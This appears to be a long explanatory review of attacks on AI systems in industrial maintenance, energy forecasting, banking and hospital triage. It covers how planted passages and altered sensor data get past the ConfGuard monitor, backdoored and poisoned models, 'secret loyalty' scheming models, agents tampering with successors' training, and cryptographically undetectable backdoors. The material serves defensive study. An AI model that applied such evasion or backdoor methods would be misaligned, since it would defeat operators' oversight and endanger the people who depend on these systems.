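For each machine, they use the largest share it shows at that tolerance or any wider one. The added 1 allows for a new machine on which the monitor escalates every window. With 50 machines, the shares can total at most 1.55, an average of 3.1% per machine. With fewer than 19 machines, no tolerance satisfies the condition, and a 1% target would require at least 99 machines. The guarantee holds on average over machines similar to those in the calibration set, so one unusual machine may still cause many false alarms.

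### Checking the agent's decision

The rule about remaining life can't stop a planted passage, because the passage changes the agent's decision without changing the estimate. ConfGuard's other check compares the urgency of the agent's work order with a fixed policy. The check takes a range of 27.9 cycles on either side of the estimate, and the policy assigns that range to one of three classes: maintain now, inspect or take no action.

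In the researchers' example, the estimate is 70, so the range runs from 42.1 to 97.9. A planted passage that imitates a manufacturer's bulletin leads the agent to order immediate maintenance. The agent reports the estimate correctly, so a check on that number alone would accept the order. The policy calls for an inspection, so ConfGuard rejects the order and gives the agent one chance to correct it before a person takes over.

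The paper's maintenance policy does not fit its results. It calls for no action if the whole range around the estimate lies above 60 cycles, and for immediate maintenance only if the whole range lies below 25. Because the margin is 27.9 cycles, the estimate would have to be below −2.9 to meet the second condition, so an operator who followed the policy would almost never order immediate maintenance. The researchers' calculation of how long a slow attack takes implies a different rule, which is to order immediate maintenance once the lower end of the range reaches 25, at an estimate of about 53.

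Even if a fixed policy determines the urgency, the agent is still needed to find the procedure, choose parts and schedule a qualified technician. Without any attack, five open language models violated the policy in 41% to 65% of cases, mostly by ordering an inspection when the policy required another class. After one retry, the check did not need to escalate any of these cases, so it would be useful even in a plant that is never attacked.

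### How far an attacker could get

Arunkumar and colleagues tested the rule about remaining life on 10,196 windows from 100 simulated jet engines. For each window, they calculated whether an attacker who knew all the settings could cause a harmful decision without triggering an escalation. The attacker had one attempt and could move the estimate by up to 65 cycles. A healthy engine had more than 60 cycles left, and a failing one had fewer than 25.

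The table compares a fixed range with the best-performing version of ConfGuard for each set of machines. That version used 30 past estimates for the engines and ten for the metro unit.

| Machines | Healthy windows where the attacker could force maintenance | Failing windows where the attacker could suppress it | Clean windows that ConfGuard escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated engines, one operating condition | 52.9% with a fixed range, 4.6% with ConfGuard | 15.1% and 0% | 2.7% |
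| Simulated engines, six operating conditions | 22.1% and 3.8% | 80.8% and 9.9% | 3.0% |
| Air-supply unit on the Porto metro | 99.8% and 10.4% | 50.0% and 18.3% | 7.5% |

The results are weakest for the metro unit, the only real machine in the table. Its records contain only two failures, too few to calibrate the false alarm rate over whole histories.

A detector of unusual sensor readings did better than ConfGuard against one fixed attack, catching every altered window. But an attacker who knew the detector's threshold and adapted to it could force maintenance in 50.4% of healthy windows, compared with 4.6% for ConfGuard. ConfGuard limits the change in the estimate itself. The detector's score has no direct physical meaning, so an estimate can change a great deal while the score stays below the threshold.

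The researchers also tested the complete system with an agent running Qwen3-14B, an open language model. Planted passages produced the attacker's chosen urgency in 29% of cases when the agent had only a defensive prompt, and in none with ConfGuard. The zero follows from the design, because the check rejects every order whose urgency differs from the policy, and the researchers define a successful attack by that same difference. Altered sensor readings caused harm in 54% of the relevant cases with the prompt alone and 12% with ConfGuard.

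Using only the check on urgency raised the success rate of the sensor attack to 88%. Without that check, the agent often ordered a harmless inspection. The check rejected those orders and instructed the agent to follow the policy, which relied on a false estimate. An operator who installs only this check could therefore be worse off than one who installs neither part of the system.

### What gets past the monitor

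ConfGuard's *trusted base*, the parts an attacker must not control for its security argument to hold, includes the remaining-life model, the calibration data, the fixed policy and the monitor's own code. This is a strong assumption about a supply chain, especially if one vendor provides both the agent and the monitor. A compromised life model that always added 70 cycles would still obey the physical rule, because its estimates would fall by one each cycle. An engine with 20 cycles left would appear to have 90, and the policy would call for no action.

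An attacker can also move the estimate in small steps, because each accepted value enters the history and shifts the next expected value towards it. Moving an estimate from the cap to a false alarm takes at least four windows. In a test with an idealised attacker who replanned at every window, 63.8% of healthy windows still ended in a false alarm, compared with 100% under the fixed range. Updating the reference only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced the false-alarm rate to 48.0%, but with inspections every 50 cycles it was 65.5%.

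ConfGuard's complete protection against suppression on the simulated engines also applies only to a single attempt. A persistent attacker suppressed maintenance 22.1% of the time with or without ConfGuard. The remaining-life model itself limited this attack, because its estimates were much harder to push upwards than downwards.

ConfGuard misses planted text that leaves the urgency correct but changes the part number, the technician's qualification or the service window. These attacks worked in 16% of cases with ConfGuard and 18% without it. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that such errors cost $100 to $2,000 each, compared with $50,000 for a missed failure, and argue that none of them destroys the machine. This seems optimistic for a wrong part in a jet engine. Adding a check on where the data came from stopped the attacks but sent 24% of those cases to a person.

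An attacker who can't change the decision can trigger the monitor deliberately. In one test, this forced escalation in 96.1% of cases. The researchers assume that a planner spends half an hour on each escalation, so a plant with 200 maintenance decisions a day would need 96 hours of planners' time each day, instead of about three. The plant would quickly notice, but a failing machine could wait unnoticed in the queue, just as alerts about harmless payments can keep a bank investigator from getting to money laundering. ConfGuard has no defence against deliberate triggering.

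### Forecasts that look physically plausible

Electricity demand and solar output can rise and fall, so no rule as strict as the one for remaining life applies to forecasts of them. An attacker can choose a false forecast that looks like an ordinary day. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that forecast local energy resources for electricity distribution networks. The attacker first poisons the training data and later inserts a trigger into the recent readings that the model forecasts from.

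The attacker therefore needs access during both training and use. The researchers assume that he doesn't know the forecasting model's internal design, but their method trains that model together with the trigger generator. The method therefore suits a compromised supplier better than someone who can only contribute data.

One attack on forecasts uses the operator's costs to find the hours in which a forecast error does the most damage. It then picks real past patterns that would be expensive for the operator and adjusts them within physical limits. A battery operator, for example, might lose little from a wrong forecast at midday, but if the forecast overestimates the power available in the evening, the operator may empty the battery in the afternoon and have to buy electricity at the peak price. Compared with an earlier method, the attack distorted the forecast less but caused a larger operating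 loss. It also disrupted all three network tasks in the researchers' tests.

An operator learns the actual demand or output within a day, so it would probably soon notice a large constant forecast bias, but not a backdoor that activates only on an unusually cold evening.

Earlier work used simpler attacks. *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes experiments by Liang and colleagues in which altered load or temperature records corrupted demand forecasts even when detectors were running. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines how errors caused by an attacker who alters the outside data sent to a forecasting server affect power restoration after an outage. Such an attacker could do harm when the network has little spare capacity.

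*Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) gives an idea of the possible cost, although it models false grid data instead of a poisoned model. The simulated grid cost about $135,000 an hour to run before the attack. A moderate attack added $24,100 an hour, or about 18%, and forced the operator to cut off 126 MW of demand. A stronger attack added $40,200 an hour and forced the operator to cut off 234.9 MW.

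A small, lasting bias can be even more expensive in a system that stores energy than in lending, because each day's error carries over into the next. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) models Brazilian hydropower with forecasts that persistently overestimate inflow, with no attacker involved. The operator uses up the reservoirs instead of running thermal power stations. Later it has to turn to the most expensive stations and, if those aren't enough, cut off customers. Over 2,000 simulations, the average five-year cost, including a heavy penalty for unmet demand, was about seven times as high as under the comparison policy.

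### What the cyber agencies advise

CISA's voluntary guidance of December 2025 says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It recommends that people stay involved when AI actively controls equipment, and that the plant revert to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's outputs fall below set standards. It also recommends training staff to check those outputs against other sensors or their own senses. These checks would help catch a constant error in the life model, which ConfGuard's rule would accept.

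The guidance also tells operators to ask vendors for a list of software components, the location of any hosted models and a warning if the AI may give improper advice. Operators should be able to switch AI features off. The guidance recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. This makes it harder for a compromised model to reach the machinery, but a person may still act on the model's false recommendation.

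One example in the guidance assesses an AI system for predicting generator failures. It lists premature replacement as the risk but omits missed failures, which cost 250 times as much as unnecessary maintenance in Arunkumar and colleagues' estimates.

In 2026, the agencies focused more on limiting the damage after a breach. On 8 October, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on applying "zero trust" to operational technology. Under this approach, operators assume intruders may already be inside the network and keep verifying users, devices and communications. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that the NSA says integrating AI creates new attack surfaces. However, a verified device can still run a model that gives wrong answers. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* adds that older equipment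 may not support these controls.

Australia's advice is more demanding. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, the Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to run essential services for three months without any outside connection. An operator that could do this could also keep running without a hosted model that had been compromised. Few operators seem ready. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a disconnected plant can still use its own automation.

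Many operators also don't know which decisions to protect. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey in which 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Only 7.6% said testing had made them very confident in their AI protections. Security vendors sponsored the survey and benefit from such results, but the figures fit the other evidence.

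### One upstream fault, many operators

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that infrastructure operators, like banks, can depend on the same model, library or update service. They call this risk "common-mode exposure" in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency published in August.

Shared errors are more dangerous in a power grid than in lending, because together they can exceed a single physical limit. Suppose ten local networks draw on a common reserve of 200 MW, and each has a typical forecast error of 30 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical combined error is about 95 MW. If a compromised model makes all ten networks underestimate demand by 30 MW at the same time, the combined error is 300 MW, and the reserve falls short by 100 MW.

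The review also describes a scenario in which a grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker compromises an upstream document source or a model update, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. The action stresses neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the repair.

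Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how AI failures spread between infrastructures. They kept 226 sources for detailed review and assigned 23 to this subject and 157 to new capabilities for attack and defence, counting some under more than one subject. Their scenario is plausible, but nobody yet knows how often a shared fault would get past local safeguards. They recommend that operators map their dependencies, limit what each AI system may do and prepare to restore an earlier version. An operator can do much of this within its own plant but, like a bank, usually can't see who else uses the same upstream model.

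## Threat models and proof of origin

An organisation that can't see inside its supplier has to make assumptions about what happens there. A *threat model* is a written record of those assumptions. It covers the asset to protect, the attacker, his access and aim, and the trusted base that he doesn't control.

For the bank that bought its loan model from a supplier, the asset might be the year's loan approvals. The attacker is an engineer at the supplier who can alter the weights before release and wants undeserved loans for twenty accomplices. The trusted base includes the bank's threshold, its fixed rules and the supplier's signing key. If the engineer can also use that key, the bank's signature check will accept any weights he signs. Calling a system secure therefore means little without specifying the attacker and the parts he must not control.

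*Threat Modeling for AI*, an Intel paper by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), starts with eight types of asset, including datasets, model parameters and validation test results, and grades how much control an attacker has over each. An attacker who can rewrite a tool's description can add to a model's input but can't read or replace the rest of it. One who can rewrite the training data can "influence" the model, which the paper usually ranks below changing the model directly. Influence can still be very useful to an attacker, as Boisvert and colleagues showed with 100 poisoned examples.

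Under the Intel method, buyers write down and justify their assumptions about components they can't inspect, which suits a hospital or a bank. But its list of assets includes nothing beyond the model's outputs and explanations, so a bank would have to add its threshold, rules and loan officers.

### What the catalogues cover

Security teams often build threat models from public catalogues of attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains one for AI called *ATLAS* (2026). Its July version lists six routes for a supply chain compromise: hardware, software, data, models, the registries that hold packaged software, and the tools that agents use. It has separate entries for poisoned training data and manipulated models.

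Each technique also has a rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, based on the evidence that attackers can use it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines Feasible as shown to work in a research or academic setting. A technique's rating may not apply to all its variants. Manipulating a model is rated Realized, but only one of its four variants, embedding malware in a model file, has that rating. Poisoning the weights is rated Demonstrated. These ratings fit the public record of malicious code and stolen credentials.

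ATLAS rates poisoned training data as Realized, but that doesn't mean anyone has confirmed that it changed a loan decision or diagnosis. Its entry "Erode AI Model Integrity" covers making a model perform badly until its owner loses confidence in it, whereas an attacker trying to shift decisions wants the owner to stay confident. The catalogue's general description of impact fits that goal better, since it mentions business processes that look fine but work to the attacker's benefit.

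The security foundation OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list of the ten greatest risks to language-model applications in August. Supply chain risks are fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Both fell one place because excessive agency, which means giving AI systems too much freedom to act, rose from sixth to third. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's summary, notes that practitioners' votes and incident data sometimes disagreed. For example, prompt injection ranks first despite limited incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A bank therefore shouldn't treat the ranking as a measure of how often each attack happens.

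The OWASP list has no separate entry for attacks that change a decision. If a planted guideline causes a wrong refusal of housing benefit, the attack could fall under the entries for supply chain risks, poisoning or retrieval weaknesses. The list also covers only language model applications, so it is little help with a random forest that flags fraud.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives each kind of attack in its machine learning taxonomy a code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) uses these codes in its guidance on AI supply chains, assigning five to poisoned data and three to poisoned models. One of the three is from the same group as malicious model files. The guidance describes two effects of poisoned data: a general bias or loss of performance, and a malicious response to a specific feature. These roughly correspond to diffuse and targeted shifts.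 Low-quality data has no code because it isn't an intentional attack. An investigator who finds a biased model may not know whether anyone intended the bias, and therefore whether a code applies.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues criticise ATLAS because a defender has to take one attack at a time and check each of its steps against the product. This requires knowledge of every stage of development, which a buyer rarely has. Catalogues like ATLAS are most useful as checklists of how a component might go wrong, once the buyer knows which decisions it wants to protect.

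### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy paper on protecting the most advanced models, distinguishes attacks that aim to make a model less capable (*sabotage*) from those that aim to make it serve the attacker (*subversion*). Adding random label errors to a fraud model's training data is sabotage, whereas planting a rule that approves accomplices is subversion.

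Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion into three levels. The mildest is a systematic political bias. The next is a basic backdoor, which responds to a trigger. The most sophisticated is a "secret loyalty", where the model schemes for the attacker in many situations without a trigger. They thought that models didn't yet have the awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but might soon. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July suggests that independence is no longer much of an obstacle.

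They consider nation-states the most likely attackers, followed by insiders, including executives, who can often override security controls. They also name misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their successors, and terrorist organisations, which would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data. Their main example of a real attack is from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

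Their first concern is poisoned training data. They also worry about an attacker swapping a finished model for a poisoned one, but give other direct changes to the weights lower priority because they expect them to be easy to detect. They propose securing the infrastructure, auditing both the data and the model, and using controls to limit the damage a compromised model can do in use.

These priorities are reasonable for a national security agency worried about frontier models, but they fit a lender or a hospital poorly. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because they expect tampering to pay less than ransomware or theft. They discuss one scheme for profit, in which an attacker biases the models that investment firms use and trades ahead of them, but they doubt it because the effect on trades is unpredictable and the timing is difficult. Tampering to get an undeserved loan avoids both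 problems because the borrower receives the money directly. Their view is consistent with the record so far, since criminals in known cases have stolen credentials instead of altering decisions.

They also call systematic bias straightforward to detect, because an evaluator only has to ask enough political questions. A bias of three points against a tenth of loan applicants is harder to find, because the evaluator would have to guess which group to examine and know what scores its members should have had.

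Their confidence about detecting altered weights has a similar weakness. Setting weights to zero or adding random noise leaves obvious traces, such as a sudden rise in the model's error. But the Microsoft researchers who edited seven neurons chose ones that hardly affect ordinary behaviour, so the model's error would barely change. Comparing the file with a trusted copy would reveal the edit immediately.

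### A threat model for one triage tool

A threat model for high-stakes decision systems has to include ordinary suppliers and people motivated by money. For example, an emergency department might use an AI tool to rank arriving patients by urgency. The supplier fine-tuned an open model on past visits that a contractor had labelled as urgent or not, and delivered the model to the hospital as a file. When a patient arrives, a connector fetches her heart rate and blood pressure, and the model rates her urgency. The tool also looks up guidelines on where to send patients with minor complaints. A language model on an outside provider's servers writes a summary for the triage nurse. The attacks in the table are scenarios.

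| Component reached | Protected decision | Who gains | Shift | First observable sign | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Which patients count as urgent | An insurer that pays less for non-urgent visits | Diffuse | Fewer urgent ratings, or more patients who get worse while waiting | A senior doctor, for patients still waiting |
| Model file | Whether one patient is seen at once | Someone who wants that patient harmed | Targeted | The patient gets worse in the waiting room | The triage nurse, if she notices in time |
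| Connector | Whether one patient skips the queue | The attacker's accomplice | Targeted | The nurse's own reading differs from the record | The triage nurse |
| Guidelines | Where patients with back pain go | A private clinic | Diffuse | Referrals to that clinic rise | The doctor who signs the referral |
| Hosted language model | Whether the nurse corrects a wrong rating | A hostile state | Either | A summary leaves out something in the record | The triage nurse, by reading the record |

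A nurse can change an urgency rating in seconds, but that doesn't undo the hours a patient has already waited. If someone has tampered with the labels or the model file, the first sign may be a patient in worse condition, so the hospital needs to catch these attacks before it uses the tool. The triage nurse is the remedy in three of the five rows, so a hospital that cuts her post because the tool works well loses all three remedies.

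The trusted base includes the bedside monitors and the software that displays the queue. An attacker who controlled the display could reorder patients without altering any of the five components.

Controls on origin can stop some of the attacks in these rows before they reach a patient. They do this by providing *provenance*, verifiable evidence of where a component came from and how it was made.

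### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from every byte of a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The supplier signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature:

h = H(file)

s = Sign(private key, h)

The hospital recomputes h from the file it received and checks that s is a valid signature for h. A valid signature proves that somebody signed an identical file with the supplier's key. The check therefore detects the attack in the model-file row if the attacker swapped the file after signing. It also detects changes made to the connector's software or to a guideline after the hospital approved it, but a connector with genuine software can still pass on a false reading from elsewhere.

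Hashing and signing are mature techniques that require few resources, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends both for data, models and software. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence against swapped models is signed checkpoints with a check at each stage of development. They also propose requiring several people to approve each release.

The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. Some file formats package the weights with a template that turns a user's request into the model's input. On 31 July, MITRE added a technique in which an attacker inserts hidden instructions into that template without changing the weights. A hospital that checked only the weights would miss this. If the hospital's engineers compress the model after delivery, the supplier's signature doesn't cover the new file. The hospital would need to test the compressed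 version and record its fingerprint.

The main limit of signing is that it doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the model was signed. If someone at the contractor alters the training labels before the supplier trains and signs the model, the signature is still valid and still proves who signed it. The Australian guidance acknowledges that such checks don't cover changes made before publication.

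How much a signature check reduces the overall risk depends on whether attacks happen before or after signing. If the yearly chance of a compromise is 0.9% before signing and 0.1% after it, a perfect check lowers the total from about 1% to 0.9%. If the figures are reversed, it lowers the total to 0.1%. Nobody has good data on the real proportions.

A stolen key weakens the proof further, because the signature then shows only that someone had the key.

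### Build records and bills of materials

A *build record* is a signed statement of how the supplier made a model. It lists the fingerprints of the model and of the base model, dataset, program and settings used to produce it. An investigator who finds a bad batch of labels can use these records to identify every model trained on it.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the address and date of each web source, every filter or change they applied to the data, and which model wrote any AI-generated text. The model's identity matters because a model can pass a hidden trait to another through text that looks harmless, if both come from the same base model. The filters also need protection, because an attacker might replace one with a worse version. Developers can test for this by planting known bad examples and checking that the filter still removes them.

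A build record proves only what the supplier's build system reported. It can guard against someone swapping the model file inside the supplier, provided that the attacker doesn't control the system that writes the records. It doesn't guard against poisoned training labels, because it would accurately record the fingerprint of the poisoned labels. But once someone discovered the poisoning, the hospital could use the record to identify which tools to withdraw. Recording the inputs to a small fine-tuning job takes modest effort. According to the Australian guidance, methods for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

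An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software inside an AI system. The hospital's list for the triage tool would name the open base model, the contractor's dataset and the packages in the connector. If researchers announce a backdoor in that base model, the hospital can search its lists instead of writing to every supplier.

A bill of materials is a supplier's declaration, so by itself it proves nothing and rules out none of the listed threats. A supplier can leave out a component by mistake, or because its own contractor never disclosed it. Signatures and build records make the list more useful by tying each name to a particular file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require these lists, but describes the AI versions as still emerging. A hospital buying in 2026 should expect better information about software packages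 than about training data.

### Attesting the running model

None of this helps much with the hosted language model, because the hospital never receives a file. *Hardware attestation* lets a server give evidence of what it is running:

1. The hospital sends the server a new random number.
2. A protected part of the server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and model in use.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that the manufacturer installed.
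4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it approved.

The random number prevents a dishonest operator from reusing an old answer. A successful check proves that the approved model was loaded on that machine at that time, if the hardware and its manufacturer are trustworthy. The check prevents secret substitution of a hosted model only if the patient's data and the reply also travel through an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine. Otherwise, a relay could send the check to the attested machine and the patient's record to a different one.

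A fingerprint check made only when a model loads would miss later changes to its weights in memory, such as those Eclypsium's researchers made. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend checking periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also warn that an attacker could swap the standing instructions that accompany every request for ones containing a backdoor's trigger, so the approved fingerprint should cover those instructions too.

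Attestation of hosted models is much less mature than signing. Liu and colleagues found that no provider cryptographically guarantees that the customer receives the model's output unaltered. The hospital can't add the missing hardware evidence by itself, and someone would have to approve a new model fingerprint after each legitimate update. As with signing, a model poisoned before approval would pass every check.

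### Reproducing the training

The most ambitious control is to prove how a model's weights were produced. With ordinary software, a developer can publish the source code and build instructions, and a customer can build the program and check that its fingerprint matches the developer's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends the same approach for models. But training usually involves randomness, so two untampered runs on the same data can produce different weights and different fingerprints.

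Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training that gives exactly the same result each time, so that an independent auditor could repeat it. A supplier could instead store evidence from every step, such as the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds. The storage needed depends on the size of the model and the number of steps. A model with eight billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the weights alone from 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would fill 16 terabytes, which a supplier could afford. For a model with five trillion parameters trained over 100,000 steps, the weights would fill a million terabytes.

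Verifiable training is therefore more realistic for the supplier that adapts the triage model than for the company that trained the base model, though it isn't yet routine for either. If it worked, it would prove that the declared data and program produced the delivered weights. This would address the threat in the model-file row, even if someone swapped the file before signing. It wouldn't address the threat in the training-labels row, because an auditor who repeats the training on poisoned labels gets the same poisoned model.

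Someone has to examine the data itself, and even a very accurate filter can let through enough poisoned documents for an attack to work. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents from a training set of 100 trillion tokens. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker must plant 250,000, which is still only 0.00029% of the text. They conclude that filters need extraordinary accuracy. But planting 250,000 documents is far harder than planting 250, so such a filter would be a serious obstacle to an outsider. It would be less effective against an insider who can study the filter and write examples that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which even an AI judge given an exact description of the attack failed to remove the poisoned examples.

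The triage supplier could also pay a second contractor to label a random tenth of the visits. Suppose the first contractor labelled 10,000 visits, an attacker reversed 400 of the labels, and honest contractors disagree on 10% of cases. The 1,000 visits labelled twice would normally produce about 100 disagreements. The attack would raise this to about 132, which is more than three standard deviations above normal and enough to prompt an investigation. If the attacker needed only 100 false labels for a backdoor, there would be about 108 disagreements, which could easily be chance, so double labelling is better at catching a diffuse shift than a targeted one.

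The guidelines row has the same weakness as the training labels. A signature can prove that the head of department approved the guideline on back pain, but not that she had an honest source for it.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act's duty to guard high-risk systems against attacks such as data poisoning does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. A hospital that buys a triage tool in October 2026 may therefore use it for a year or more before these duties apply, and would have to get any earlier protection through the contract.

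The Australian guidance is a good source of contract terms. It appeared in October 2025, was last revised in March 2026, and has the support of cyber agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises organisations to ask for audit rights and prompt incident reports, keep a register of tested and approved model versions, and quarantine outside data until they have checked it. It also warns that a comparison with old results is worthless if an attacker has corrupted them too, so the hospital should sign and protect its own test cases.

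Some of the guidance is too optimistic in describing pruning, compression and fine-tuning as effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes to a model. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors in base models survived fine-tuning on clean data, and compression activated the planted behaviour in research that Smith and Ingram cite. A hospital that compressed a suspect model could therefore activate planted behaviour while believing the model was clean.

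Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do more, including running exercises in which security teams try to poison frontier models and funding research on detection. They also propose a centre where frontier developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. A hospital that found a strange pattern in its triage ratings would belong to neither group, so it would need another way to warn other hospitals using the same tool.

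## Testing a delivered model for hidden behaviour

A valid signature can confirm that a bank's loan model came from the right supplier, but someone may have poisoned the model before it was signed, so the bank also has to test the model itself. The usual acceptance test runs the model on a random sample of past applications and compares its answers with the correct ones. This measures ordinary accuracy well but is a poor way to find a backdoor.

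Suppose a share q of applications contains the trigger. A random sample of n applications then includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 20 of 100,000 applicants are accomplices, q is 0.0002. A test of 1,000 applications then has an 18% chance of including at least one of theirs, and the bank would need to test about 15,000 for a 95% chance. Even then, the few wrong approvals the trigger caused would not stand out among the model's ordinary errors.

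The formula also assumes that the trigger already occurs in the bank's data. If the accomplices apply only after the bank has accepted the model, q is zero, and a random sample of any size will miss the backdoor. The bank would have to guess the trigger. It could try every word on a list of 24,000, but that list yields 576 million two-word phrases and about 14 trillion three-word ones.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

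Some backdoors would defeat even a much cleverer search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can sell a "profile-cleaning" service, in which it tells applicants how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model always approves them.

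In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains the model and produces a key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a very similar input for which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program, meaning one that needs only a realistic amount of computing, can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. Under *black-box undetectability*, this holds for programs that can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Under *white-box undetectability*, it holds even for programs that also have every weight and the training data.

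The black-box construction uses digital signatures, the same technique that suppliers use to sign model files. The altered model treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as those last digits, as a possible signature on it. A hidden routine checks the signature and, if it is valid, gives the attacker's answer. Genuine applications practically never contain a valid signature, so they get the model's normal answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

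This works for any model and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If the bank caught a few of the company's customers, it could confirm that the model wrongly approves their applications, but it couldn't use those applications to construct another that the model would wrongly approve. Someone with the weights might notice the checking routine, which the researchers did not try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that activates it.

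The white-box constructions are harder to achieve and cover far fewer models. The main one applies to models of the form

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

where x is the application. The supplier picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest supplier picks the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the key to any application then reverses the sign of every cosine, and so the decision. The supplier uses the correct data and training program, and cheats only in the random numbers. To detect this, an auditor would have to solve problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently.

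### Remedies that don't depend on detection

If the bank can't detect a backdoor, it might still prevent or disable it. It could require the supplier to prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The white-box backdoors would pass this check, so the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes the supplier considerably more computing than training the model. The method also suits only customers who know exactly how to train the model and just rent the computers, whereas most banks hire a supplier because they lack that expertise.

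A bank might instead train the delivered model a little further, hoping to disturb the backdoor. An attacker can prevent this too. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A bank that tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that training had no effect, and would have good reason to reject the model.

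Their third remedy is to add random noise to many copies of each application and average the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the application, the change no longer affects the result, even if the model is malicious. But the bank has to guess how large the attacker's changes will be. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate for every applicant. Varying the requested amount by a few pounds does little harm, but randomly adding and removing a bankruptcy would ruin the decision.

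### How far the proofs reach

These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist, but the ones attackers plant in practice may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think a backdoor planted through poisoned data probably leaves traces that an auditor with access to the model could find.

Later work has extended the proofs to more kinds of model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) includes language models. Both proofs apply only if the supplier builds the model in certain ways.

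| Construction | Models covered | Access that doesn't reveal it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features, Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Finding a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard |
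| Random first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the others | Weights, even with unlimited computing power | Lattice problems are hard, so that only the attacker can use the backdoor |
| Obfuscation, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* | Networks and language models that contain scrambled circuits | Weights | Secure program obfuscation exists |

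The cosine-feature backdoor also gives the supplier no power that a skilled outsider lacks, because, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better. With their own construction, only the supplier can find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. The earlier backdoors instead made the model treat nearly identical inputs differently.

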